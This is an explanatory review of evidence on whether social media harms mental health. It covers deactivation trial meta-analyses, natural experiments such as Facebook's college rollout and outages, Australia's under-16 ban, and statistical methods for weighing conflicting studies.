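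The statistician Matthew Jané thought this evidence was weaker than it looked. In *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024), he reran the analysis and found only four reduction studies shorter than a week, with a 95% interval for their average effect from −0.44 to 0.10. After Babel wanted to exclude one of the four, which had an effect of −0.36, for breaking Ferguson's own selection rules. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch had treated two weeks as the cutoff for long trials. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024), Jané reported that counting only trials longer than two weeks roughly halved the estimated benefit. He then started his own meta-analysis but took down the preliminary results over concerns about data quality.

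Jané's first analysis also helps explain why meta-analyses tend to report larger benefits than the biggest trials. He used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average. Each study gets a weight of:

weight = 1 / (τ² + v)

Here v is the uncertainty in the study's own estimate, which shrinks as the sample grows, and τ² is the variance in true effects between studies. Jané estimated τ² at about 0.056. For the 2018 Facebook trial, which had 1,661 people in this dataset, v was 0.002 and the weight was about 17. For a study of 86 people, v was 0.048 and the weight was about 10. The larger study had 19 times as many people but less than twice the influence. Even the 2020 Facebook trial, with 17,802 people in its final survey, would get a weight of only about 18.

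This weighting is reasonable if the studies are estimating different effects, but it gives small studies a lot of influence, and small studies with unremarkable results are less likely to be published. Effect sizes from small studies also depend heavily on how they are calculated. For a British trial of a one-week break with 140 participants, Ferguson calculated an effect of 0.80 SD, while Allcott and colleagues calculated 0.47 SD.

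Later reviews still disagree. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, and May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, found benefits, as did the 2026 preprint *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*. But *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) detected none.

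| Analysis | Studies pooled | Outcome | Average benefit in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson (2024) | 27, including brief exposure experiments | Mixed | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| After Babel, after corrections | 25 of Ferguson's studies | Mixed | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| After Babel, narrower selection | 11 that measured depression or anxiety | Mixed | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) |
| *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* | 10, complete abstinence only | Positive and negative mood, life satisfaction | None significant |
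| Burnell and colleagues | 32, abstinence or limits | Any measure of well-being | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| May and colleagues | 10, abstinence or limits | Depression | 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35, at least 24 hours | Depression | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) |

The highest estimates come from analyses focused on depression, and the lowest from those that include brief laboratory exposures or measure general mood and life satisfaction. In the 2020 Facebook trial, however, the improvement was larger for happiness (0.064 SD) than for depression (0.039 SD) or anxiety (0.028 SD), which is evidence against explaining the gap by a stronger effect of social media on depression than on happiness. It is plausible that the average benefit of a few weeks off is positive but well below 0.2 SD, and that the higher estimates are partly due to small trials.

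In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), Ferguson still maintained that research had never consistently linked social media to poor mental health in young people. At the other extreme, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* estimated that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That figure is extrapolated from trials in which mostly college-aged volunteers cut down individually for a few weeks. The trials did not estimate the effect of everyone cutting down at once.

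### Expectations and Project Mercury

People who quit social media for a study know that they have quit, and most have heard that using it is bad for them. They may report feeling better because they expect to, or because they think the researchers want to hear it. Nearly every trial depends on participants' own reports of how they feel. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a systematic review, rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality. One of the main problems was that participants knew which group they were in.

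Some studies have no randomly assigned comparison group. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) covered an experiment in which young adults chose whether to take the break. The improvement among those who took it could partly reflect who volunteered, or a period of low mood that would have ended anyway.

Researchers can reduce the effect of expectations by asking the control group to do something similar. The 2020 election trials took the control group off the platform for a week. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes another version, in which the control group restricts a different activity. If both groups have given something up, expectations are less likely to explain a difference between them.

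Meta raised the problem of expectations internally after an experiment produced an unwelcome result. In 2019 it began Project Mercury to study how its apps affected polarization, news habits and well-being, according to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*. In 2020 its scientists, working with the survey firm Nielsen, found that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. These details became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts' filing alleges that Meta stopped the work without publishing it and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results.

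At least one employee disagreed, writing, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," in a message that Firstpost quoted from the filing. Meta has said publicly that it stopped the study because its methods were flawed, HackerNoon reported.

The objection about expectations is reasonable, since years of bad press could have led people to say they felt better without Facebook. But it applies to most of the published trials too, and Meta could have tested it by running a better-designed study. The filing comes from one side of a lawsuit, and press reports of it don't give the sample size or the size of the effects, so nobody can properly compare Mercury with the published trials. Mercury's reported result is in the same direction as that of the 2020 election trial, which Meta helped to run and had agreed not to block. Mercury is mainly a reason to worry about unpublished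 studies, since a company that publishes only the results it likes will bias any meta-analysis that includes them.

### Does withdrawal hide the benefit?

Critics of social media can use withdrawal to explain away any null result from a short trial. To test this explanation, researchers should assign people at random to different lengths of abstinence and ask them every day how they feel. A dip in mood followed by a recovery would support it.

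Jeffrey Hall and colleagues ran such a trial, comparing groups that gave up social media for one, two, three or four weeks with a control group. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* reports that even four weeks had no effect on daily well-being or loneliness. But the trial had only 130 participants, about 26 per group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The same paper describes a study in which people limited themselves to ten minutes a day for nine weeks and felt no better, a result that withdrawal is unlikely to explain. In the paper's own experiment, a week of restriction had mixed effects on mood and did not increase people's desire to use the sites, as a craving would. Withdrawal may still affect some heavy users, but these trials provide little evidence that it hides a large benefit for most people.

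### Adults standing in for children

Twenge's charge is about teenagers, but every study that Burnell and colleagues pooled used college students or adults, with an average age of 23. The participants in the 2020 election trials were all at least 18, and many had used social media for years. Adolescents might respond more strongly. Haidt and Rausch argue in their chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) that puberty is a sensitive period, when repeated experiences have unusually large effects on the brain. If those effects last, a few weeks off social media at age 20 would not reveal them.

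The few experiments on younger people have mostly tested whether they can cut down on social media. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority (2025) ran a six-week trial with 269 people aged 13 to 17, who had averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. Small interruptions when they used the apps reduced their activity by 31 to 36%. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports that their well-being and sense of connection did not decline, which is reassuring about the risks of cutting down but is not evidence of a benefit.

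Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), conducted for the British government, interviewed 13- to 17-year-olds who tried restrictions such as a limit of 15 minutes a day. Many found ways around the limits, and some said they felt frustrated at first but calmer later. Such interviews are useful for designing a trial but can't estimate an effect. An American field experiment registered on Syfrah started in September 2024, with a recruitment target of 500 children aged 11 to 14.

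### Leaving together

According to NYU Stern, Haidt and Rausch describe teenagers as caught in a "collective action trap", in which each fears losing touch with friends by quitting alone. Each would lose less if the whole group quit, because the group would have to find another way to make plans. This idea is consistent with a survey of American college students, most of whom wished that social media platforms did not exist (Deseret News, 2026). The survey doesn't prove that they would be happier without the platforms, because people can be wrong about such things.

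In the model from the previous section, quitting alone can have the opposite effect to quitting along with everyone else. Suppose that quitting alone makes a girl feel 0.05 SD worse (a = −0.05), and that having all her friends quit makes her feel 0.25 SD better (b = 0.25). An experiment that takes individuals off social media would find a small harm, while taking everyone off would produce a gain of 0.20 SD. The signs could also be reversed. A lonely boy whose friends all live elsewhere might feel better if he alone took a break, but worse if the people he talks to online left too.

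Distinguishing these cases requires cluster randomization, and the largest such trial of adolescents is about to provide some evidence. Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Dan Lewer, a public health consultant in Bradford, England, lead the IRL (In Real Life) Trial there. They plan to recruit around 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from ten secondary schools, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. Orben said her team knew of no high-quality study that had substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s and systematically examined the consequences.

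The trial randomizes whole year groups within each school, so most classmates get the same treatment. For six weeks, an app will limit the restricted pupils to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other year groups, the same app will only record use. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) lists the main outcome as anxiety, which pupils report in a questionnaire before and after. There are no results yet. Recruitment runs until March 2027, and the team hopes to finish its analysis by the middle of that summer.

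This design improves on the earlier trials by studying the right age group, covering eight platforms at once and measuring use directly. The researchers will know from those measurements whether pupils kept to the limit. The app can also record activity in phone browsers, so it may show whether pupils got around the limit.

The trial still won't estimate the effect of everyone leaving. Pupils keep an hour a day, and WhatsApp is exempt because many families rely on it. Some classmates will decline to take part, and siblings and friends in other years may have no limits. In the example above, if 60% of a pupil's friends are restricted with her, the trial would find a gain of 0.10 SD (−0.05 + 0.6 × 0.25). An individual trial would find a loss of 0.05 SD, while the full effect of everyone leaving would be a gain of 0.20 SD.

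The trial might miss even a gain of that size, because pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and quarrels. If the correlation between their anxiety levels is only 0.02 and each year group has 120 pupils, the trial has about the same statistical power as one that randomises 1,200 individuals. It could then reliably detect effects of about 0.16 SD, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for pupils' initial anxiety. A null result would not rule out an effect like the one in the 2020 election trials.

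The pupils will also know whether an app is locking them out, so expectations could still affect their answers. Six weeks may also be too short for a group of friends to build new habits, such as meeting after school. Comparing several trials would help separate these possibilities. A British trial, listed on ISRCTN as *NOMO app and teenage social media use*, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and assigned whole schools to an app that encourages pupils to cut down together through shared challenges. Another registered trial, listed on Syfrah, randomizes peer groups to four weeks of less screen time. Neither trial can reproduce the arrival of social media in a whole country, or a national age limit that keeps children from joining.

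## Using rollouts, outages, bans and trends to study whole populations

Researchers cannot give social media to half a country and keep it from the other half, but they can treat events that change who has access as natural experiments. Companies sometimes launch a platform in one place before another, or lose service for a day, and a government may ban part of the population from having accounts. Such events let researchers study whole communities, including the effects people have on one another. But nobody assigned the places at random, so researchers have to argue that the places they compare would otherwise have changed in the same way.

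### Comparing changes instead of levels

The usual method is difference-in-differences. In an invented example, Facebook reaches college A in the fall of 2004 and college B a year later. Researchers survey students at both colleges for depression in the spring before A's launch and again the spring after.

| | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A (Facebook arrives in between) | 25% | 29% | +4 points |
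| College B (no Facebook yet) | 22% | 24% | +2 points |

effect = (29 − 25) − (24 − 22) = 2 percentage points

Comparing the two colleges only in 2005 would show a gap of five points, three of which existed before Facebook. Tracking only college A would show a rise of four points, but depression was also rising at college B. Subtracting B's change from A's removes both problems.

The method assumes parallel trends: without Facebook, depression at A would have risen by the same two points as at B. The colleges can start at different levels. But if A also raised its tuition that fall, and worry about money made its students more depressed, researchers would wrongly attribute that increase to Facebook. Nobody can observe how depression at A would have changed without Facebook, so researchers check whether the two colleges had similar trends in earlier years. Similar trends make the assumption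 more plausible, but they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time as the launch.

The assumption also depends on the scale. If, without Facebook, depression had grown by the same proportion at both colleges rather than by the same number of points, A would have reached 27.3%, and the effect would be 1.7 points.

### Facebook's launch at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in stages, and students needed a college email address to join, which kept out students at colleges still waiting. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health. They worked out the launch dates at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched them to a national health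 survey with more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 in every hundred students, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Symptoms of depression and anxiety rose most, while the estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero.

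About 85% of students had an account by September 2005, but the survey did not record which ones. The estimate is therefore an average over everyone on campus, and it includes any effect on students who never joined but whose friends did. In the earlier model, where *a* is the effect of a person's own use and *b* the effect of everyone else's, this study estimates something close to *a* + *b* for a campus, which no deactivation trial has done.

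Comparing the campus estimate with those trials gives a rough idea of *b*. Braghieri and colleagues point out that the 0.07 SD effect on severe depression is close to the 0.09 SD effect on feeling depressed in the 2018 deactivation trial. If *b* were large, the campus estimate should have been much larger than the trial's. But the two studies were more than a decade apart and involved different people and a very different Facebook, so this is only weak evidence against a large collective effect.

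The main threat to the estimate is that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. More selective colleges got it first, and their students already had worse mental health. A constant gap between colleges would not bias the estimate, but different trends would. The researchers found no sign of different trends in the semesters before launch, and allowing each group of colleges its own steady trend reduced the estimate only slightly, to 0.077 SD. They also compared students who took the same survey at the same college but had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because some had started college later. Students with more exposure had worse mental health. A college-wide shock could not easily explain this, since it would have affected everyone on campus at the same time.

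Braghieri and colleagues think that students felt worse because they compared their own social lives with what they saw on Facebook, and there is some evidence for this. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also made students believe that their peers drank more, but not that they used other drugs more, an impression that photos of parties would give.

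The study's most dramatic figure, that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students from 2000 to 2019, deserves the least weight. The researchers divided their estimate of Facebook's effect on severe depression, about 3 percentage points, by a total rise of about 12 points. This assumes that the effect was the same in 2019 as in 2005 and that it did not build up with use. Their own finding about longer exposure casts doubt on the second assumption. The true share could be well above or below 24%.

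### The trouble with staggered launches

When a platform reaches many places at different times, the standard regression averages every comparison between two groups of places. In some of these comparisons, the control group consists of places that already have the platform, which can badly bias the estimate if the platform's effect grows over time.

Suppose Facebook raises depression by two points in its first year at a college and by a total of five points by its second, and that nothing else changes. College A gets it in year one and college B in year two. Between those years, depression rises by two points at B, where Facebook has just arrived, and by three points at A, where its effect is still growing. Using A as the control for B gives an estimated effect of −1 point, so Facebook appears to reduce depression even though it raised it at both colleges.

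Newer estimators fix this by comparing places that have just received the platform only with places that don't have it yet. Braghieri and colleagues tried four of them, and all four showed the harm growing over time, whereas the standard regression showed a roughly flat effect. Once the last college joins, there are no colleges left to compare with, so the newer estimators could follow the effect for only about two semesters after the launch semester. A two-year rollout therefore can't be used to measure the effects of ten years of use.

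### Hate crime in Germany and Russia

Outages provide a different kind of variation because they remove a platform from people who already depend on it. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. They tracked how often refugees were mentioned on the Facebook page of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD). In weeks when mentions rose sharply, attacks increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. They measured Facebook use by counting local followers of the AfD's page and, as a politically neutral check, of Nutella's.

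This is difference-in-differences with weeks of high and low anger in place of before and after. Towns with many AfD followers might react more strongly to news about refugees whatever medium carried it, which would bias the comparison. But in weeks with major Facebook outages, the extra attacks in high-use towns largely disappeared, although newspapers and television went on covering refugees. An outage doesn't change a town's politics, so this is good evidence that Facebook itself helped to spread the violence. There were few such weeks, however, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

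The figure that made the research famous is weaker evidence than the research design. In August 2018 the *New York Times* reported from an early draft that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. Towns with heavy use differ from other towns in many ways, so this difference is not the number of attacks that Facebook caused, though readers could easily take it that way. The outages can only show that Facebook passed on surges of hostility from week to week, and some of the resulting attacks might have happened later without it.

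The Russian study, *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2019), uses chance differences between cities in the number of VK users to estimate the social network's effect on ethnic hate crime. Pavel Durov founded VK, Russia's largest social network, in 2006 after studying at St Petersburg State University. Many of its first users were students who had overlapped with him there, and they invited friends from home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore ended up with more VK users than cities that sent them a few years earlier or later.

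More VK users led to more hate crime, but only in cities where a nationalist party had already done well before VK existed. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who shared a hatred find each other and plan attacks. The main threat to this finding is that cities with close ties to St Petersburg might differ in other ways that affect hate crime. Comparing Durov's years at the university with the years just before and after addresses most of this problem, because a city's ties to the university rarely change so fast.

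An average over all Russian cities would have hidden much of the harm. As Braghieri and colleagues note, other researchers have used the spread of VK in Russia and of Facebook worldwide to show that social media increases participation in protests. A tool that makes it easier to organize will help supporters of democracy as well as violent groups, even without a ranking algorithm.

### Launches and outages change the whole platform

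These are among the strongest findings of harm in the literature, but none of them can show that a recommender caused the harm. Facebook had no central feed until September 2006, and by then every college in the launch study already had access. Until then, students saw each other's profiles and photos by looking for them. VK showed posts in chronological order for most of the years that Bursztyn and colleagues studied. If anything, the launch study is evidence that a platform can harm mental health without a recommender.

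Germany is different because Facebook did rank its feed by 2015. But an outage removes the AfD's page, private groups and messages between friends along with the ranked feed. Researchers therefore can't use the outages to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of giving people who hate refugees a place to talk to one another. They would need a sudden change in ranking that reached some towns before others to attribute harm to the ranking.

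The effects of Facebook's early rollout may not carry over to the present. Facebook had few close substitutes when it launched in 2004, so its arrival changed a student's life more than one extra app would now. Users may also have learned to discount what they see. But today's platforms take up far more of people's time, and they are much better at predicting what will keep people using them.

### What trends can refute

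Jean Twenge's case begins with the steep rise in distress among American teenagers that started in about 2012, around the time that most of them got smartphones. Braghieri and colleagues similarly cite an 83% rise between 2008 and 2018 in the number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode.

The timing fits, but a single country's trend is compatible with almost any cause that grew over the same years, so comparing countries is a better test. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) compared how people rate their lives now with how they did in 2006–2010. Young people's ratings fell, both absolutely and relative to older adults', only in Western Europe and in the region comprising the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the other eight regions, with about 90% of the world's population, the young now rate their lives higher or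 have gained ground on people over 25. Yet social media use is similar in all these places, and Latin America combines heavy use with high youth well-being.

This refutes the claim that mass adoption of social media is enough to make a generation unhappy wherever it happens. It doesn't rule out that social media harmed young people in the countries where they did become unhappier. Suppose social media lowers well-being by 0.1 SD everywhere, while rising incomes add 0.3 SD in some regions and nothing in others. Young people would then become happier in the first group and unhappier in the second, although social media did the same harm in both. The harm might also depend on circumstances, such as how much time teenagers spend with their families.

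The pattern by sex raises the same difficulty. In a 2022 survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, girls in Western Europe who spent more than seven hours a day on social media rated their lives almost a point lower, out of ten, than girls who spent under an hour. The gap was about half that for girls elsewhere. For boys, it was half a point in Western Europe and close to zero elsewhere. A theory of harm should explain these differences. But unhappiness may also lead girls to spend more time online. Helliwell and colleagues say that the stronger links between social media use and low well-being in Western Europe and English-speaking countries do not account for the large drops in youth well-being there.

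In the same report, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch usefully separate two questions: whether social media is reasonably safe for adolescents, and whether its rapid adoption contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness in the early 2010s. They base their answer to the second partly on their answer to the first, arguing that harms on such a scale must show up in national figures. That inference is weaker than either claim alone, because a product can injure many people even if something else causes most of a national trend. Sextortion and cyberbullying, for example, are serious harms whether or not they raised the national rate of depression.

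Trends have weakened the case that social media increases polarization more. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) combined nine measures of polarization among American adults and found that it had grown fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. On eight of the nine measures, it rose more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39. If, for example, 80% of the younger group and 20% of the older one had taken up social media, and each person's own use were the main cause, polarization should have risen about four times as much among the young.

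Their later study, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, covered twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. The internet spread through all twelve, but polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five others, and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden.

Together these findings make it very hard to believe that using social media was the main direct cause of the rise in American polarization, but it could still have been an indirect cause. A retired man with no Facebook account may still watch cable news and vote, and both news channels and politicians may have changed to suit Facebook. Comparing age groups can't test this because they live in the same country and share its media. Comparing countries is a better test, but it would also miss an indirect effect that occurred only under American conditions, such as a two-party system.

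### Product traps

A trend or a launch can reveal a platform's effect on everyone, but not whether people would choose to have the platform. Many economists would infer that from what people do. If students use TikTok and would want money to give it up, they would reason, it must benefit them. Bursztyn and other colleagues (2023) challenged this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

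TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave the platform if everyone else stayed on, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, calls the cause a "negative non-user externality", meaning harm that a platform causes to people who don't use it.

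The two TikTok prices are enough to work out that cost. Set the value of a month in which nobody has TikTok at zero. Users would pay $28 to get there, so a month on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$28 to them. Leaving alone is $59 worse than that:

| Situation | Average value to a TikTok user |
|---|---|
| Nobody at the college uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$87 |

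She stays on TikTok because leaving alone would take her from −$28 to −$87, and everyone else stays for the same reason. A deactivation trial moves people from the middle row to the bottom one, because they leave while other users stay. A successful ban would move them to the top row, because everyone would leave together.

The prices reflect students' predictions about something none of them had experienced. Students may overestimate how much they would miss if they left on their own, or how much better a campus without TikTok would be, particularly if everyone moved to another app. Sunstein also describes people who were happier after a month without Facebook but still demanded a significant sum to stay off for another month. A trap or habit could explain this, and in either case the price people demand for quitting is a poor measure of how much good a platform does them.

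### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The law does not penalize children or parents. In principle, this is the experiment needed to study the trap, because the law applies to every child under 16 at once. But most of the children who were on the platforms have stayed so far.

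The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and again in March and April 2026. Its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), found that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without their own account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children who still had accounts had not needed to hide their age. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm it, and 18% said the platform had guessed it wrongly.

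An independent survey supports this. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use was steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19% reported using a fake account.

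Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teen accounts in its first year, iTnews reported. That doesn't contradict the surveys, because the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many children left. A child can have several accounts, open a new one after losing the old one, or watch without logging in.

The regulator found little change in well-being, but this is weak evidence for or against the ban because the survey would have missed even a large benefit to the children who lost accounts. If losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.2 SD, a large effect by the standards of the deactivation trials, the average child would improve by only about 0.02 SD, since the share with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between children's answers in the two surveys, a sample of 803 could reliably detect only a change of about 0.09 SD or more at the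 strict significance level the regulator used.

A half-enforced ban could also do harm that a fully enforced one would not. The bottom row of the TikTok table describes the situation of a child who loses her account while most of her friends keep theirs. There are some signs that children are getting out of the trap. The share of children who said that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. But children also reported using messaging apps and online games more often, so some may be moving to other products instead of leaving.

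The regulator will follow the children for two years. It began with 4,121 aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, and is adding phone tracking for some of them, school test results and medical records. The records will help because they don't depend on how a child feels about the ban. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) says that about half the sample may drop out at each wave, which would leave roughly 500 of the original children after the three remaining surveys. More seriously, the study has no comparison group, because the law covers the whole country. The regulator expects "stronger evidence of contribution than definitive evidence of attribution".

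It plans to compare children who stick to the restrictions with those who don't. This is the weakest part of the plan, since a 14-year-old whose parents make her give up Snapchat probably differs from one whose parents help her keep it, in ways that also affect her mood. It is fairer to compare people just under 16 with people just over it. The two groups are much alike except that the ban covers only the younger one, so a sudden gap at the cutoff would probably be due to the law. The 408-person study used this method, called a regression discontinuity design. But 15- and 16-year-olds are often friends, so interference is a problem here too, and the comparison doesn't measure the law's effect on a 10-year-old who might otherwise have joined at 12.

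Those younger children are the best reason to keep studying the ban, because a child who was 10 in 2025 could reach 16 without ever having had an account, if enforcement improves. Older teenagers have already spent years on the platforms, and any lasting effects may remain after they leave. In March the regulator announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June the government said it would double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). EconoTimes reported that legal challenges to the law were due to be heard in November.

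Other countries may supply the missing comparison group. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are pursuing similar laws. If they adopt them in different years, researchers can compare children in countries that have just introduced a ban with children in countries that haven't yet, provided they ask both groups the same questions before the first ban takes effect.

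## Combining evidence that disagrees

Governments considering a ban like Australia's will probably have to decide before researchers agree on how much social media harms teenagers. They already have surveys, deactivation trials, the study of Facebook's launch at American colleges and comparisons between countries. Counting the studies on each side would be a poor way to combine them, because a hundred surveys with the same flaw can all be wrong in the same direction.

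### Methods with different weaknesses

A better way to combine conflicting evidence is triangulation, which means comparing results from methods whose likely errors differ. Suppose three methods each have a 20% chance of wrongly indicating harm when there is none. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three wrongly indicate harm is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share a source of error, such as relying on unhappy teenagers to remember how long they spent online, the chance could still be 20%, and the second and third methods would add no evidence.

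Surveys will exaggerate the harm if unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online. Deactivation trials avoid that problem, but participants may report feeling better because they expect to. Neither error is likely in the college study, since students did not choose when Facebook arrived and were answering a general health survey. But the colleges that got Facebook first may have been changing in other ways. A modest harm would explain why all three kinds of study point the same way. Otherwise, each would have to be wrong for a different reason. The trials and the college study involved young adults, though, so they are weaker evidence about 13-year-olds.

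The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, recommended this kind of comparison in a 1965 lecture. He gave particular weight to "similar results reached in quite different ways" and listed nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. Later researchers often used them as a checklist, although Hill had warned against it. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compared them with newer methods and found some of the viewpoints much more useful than others. The table adds the difficulties that arise with social media.

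| Viewpoint | What it contributes | Difficulty with social media |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A hidden common cause is less likely to explain a large association | Nearly everyone is exposed, so few non-users remain for comparison |
| Consistency | Errors in one study are unlikely to recur in different settings | A result may fail to repeat because the app has changed |
| Specificity | A cause tied to one illness is easier to identify | Depression has many causes |
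| Temporality | A cause must come before its effect | Mood and use can affect each other within a day |
| Dose-response | Harm should usually rise with exposure | Unhappy people may choose a higher dose, and an hour of messaging is not an hour of TikTok |
| Plausibility | A known mechanism makes a cause more believable | Psychologists can suggest mechanisms for both harm and benefit |
| Coherence | The claim should fit other established facts | Few facts about such new products are established |
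| Experiment | Removing a cause should reduce the harm | Lasting harm won't disappear in a few weeks |
| Analogy | Similar causes may have similar effects | Critics choose tobacco, and defenders choose past panics about television |

Shimonovich and colleagues found little use for coherence and analogy. They also thought that a dose-response pattern is weaker evidence than people assume, because a common cause can easily produce one. They suggested replacing specificity with a negative control, an exposure or outcome that should show no association unless the study is flawed.

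Hill's viewpoints work best when the suspected cause stays the same. Cigarettes changed slowly enough for researchers to follow smokers for decades. But someone who joined Instagram in 2012 first saw a chronological feed of photos from people they followed, and later a ranked feed full of strangers' videos. A study of "ten years of Instagram" would average over several products, and its result might not apply to the current one.

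### How the same data can show a tiny or a substantial effect

Surveys provide most of the evidence about teenagers. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an influential analysis of three surveys, two American and one British, covering 355,358 adolescents. Orben gives the details in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis. Earlier researchers could choose which questions measured well-being and technology use and what to adjust for, and they could stop when they found something publishable. Orben and Przybylski instead listed every combination of choices they considered defensible and reported the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis. The British survey alone allowed about 604 million combinations, of which they ran 20,004.

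They measured each association with a standardized coefficient, β. A β of −0.05 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation higher have well-being 0.05 standard deviations lower on average. The median β was −0.035 in one American survey, −0.005 in the other, and −0.032 in the British survey. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which Orben thought was probably too little to justify changing policy. In one American survey, well-being's association with eating potatoes was 0.86 times as large as its association with technology use, and its association with being bullied was more than four times as large.

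The medians conceal large differences, as results from the British survey show:

| Choice of analysis | Median β |
|---|---|
| All technology measures | −0.032 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Video games on weekdays only | +0.013 |
| Well-being reported by the teenager | −0.046 |
| Well-being reported by a parent | About 0 |
| No adjustment for other factors | −0.068 |
| Adjustment for family, school and health | −0.005 |

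In 2022 critics reran the analysis on the same three surveys. After reproducing the original results, they separated social media from television and girls from boys, gave each well-being scale equal weight, and stopped adjusting for factors that social media might affect. Among girls, the median β for social media ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, which corresponds to roughly 1 to 6% of the variation in mental health. These associations were stronger than those for binge drinking or hard drug use.

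The choice of statistic also makes a large difference. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, a reply to another paper by Orben and Przybylski, pointed to Irish data in which 12.0% of heavy users had adjustment problems on weekdays, compared with 6.4% of light users. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 young people are heavy users and that everyone else has the light users' rate. There will then be about 70 cases, 12 of them among the heavy users. The correlation between heavy use and having problems is:

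(0.12 − 0.064) × √[(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.0696 × 0.9304)] ≈ 0.066

Squaring this gives the share of variation explained, so heavy use can nearly double the risk and still explain only 0.4% of the variation. If the whole difference were causal, bringing heavy users down to the others' rate would prevent 5.6 of the 70 cases, or 8%. The share of variation is little use to a parent of a heavy user, who needs to know about the nearly doubled risk, or to a health minister, who needs to know the 8%.

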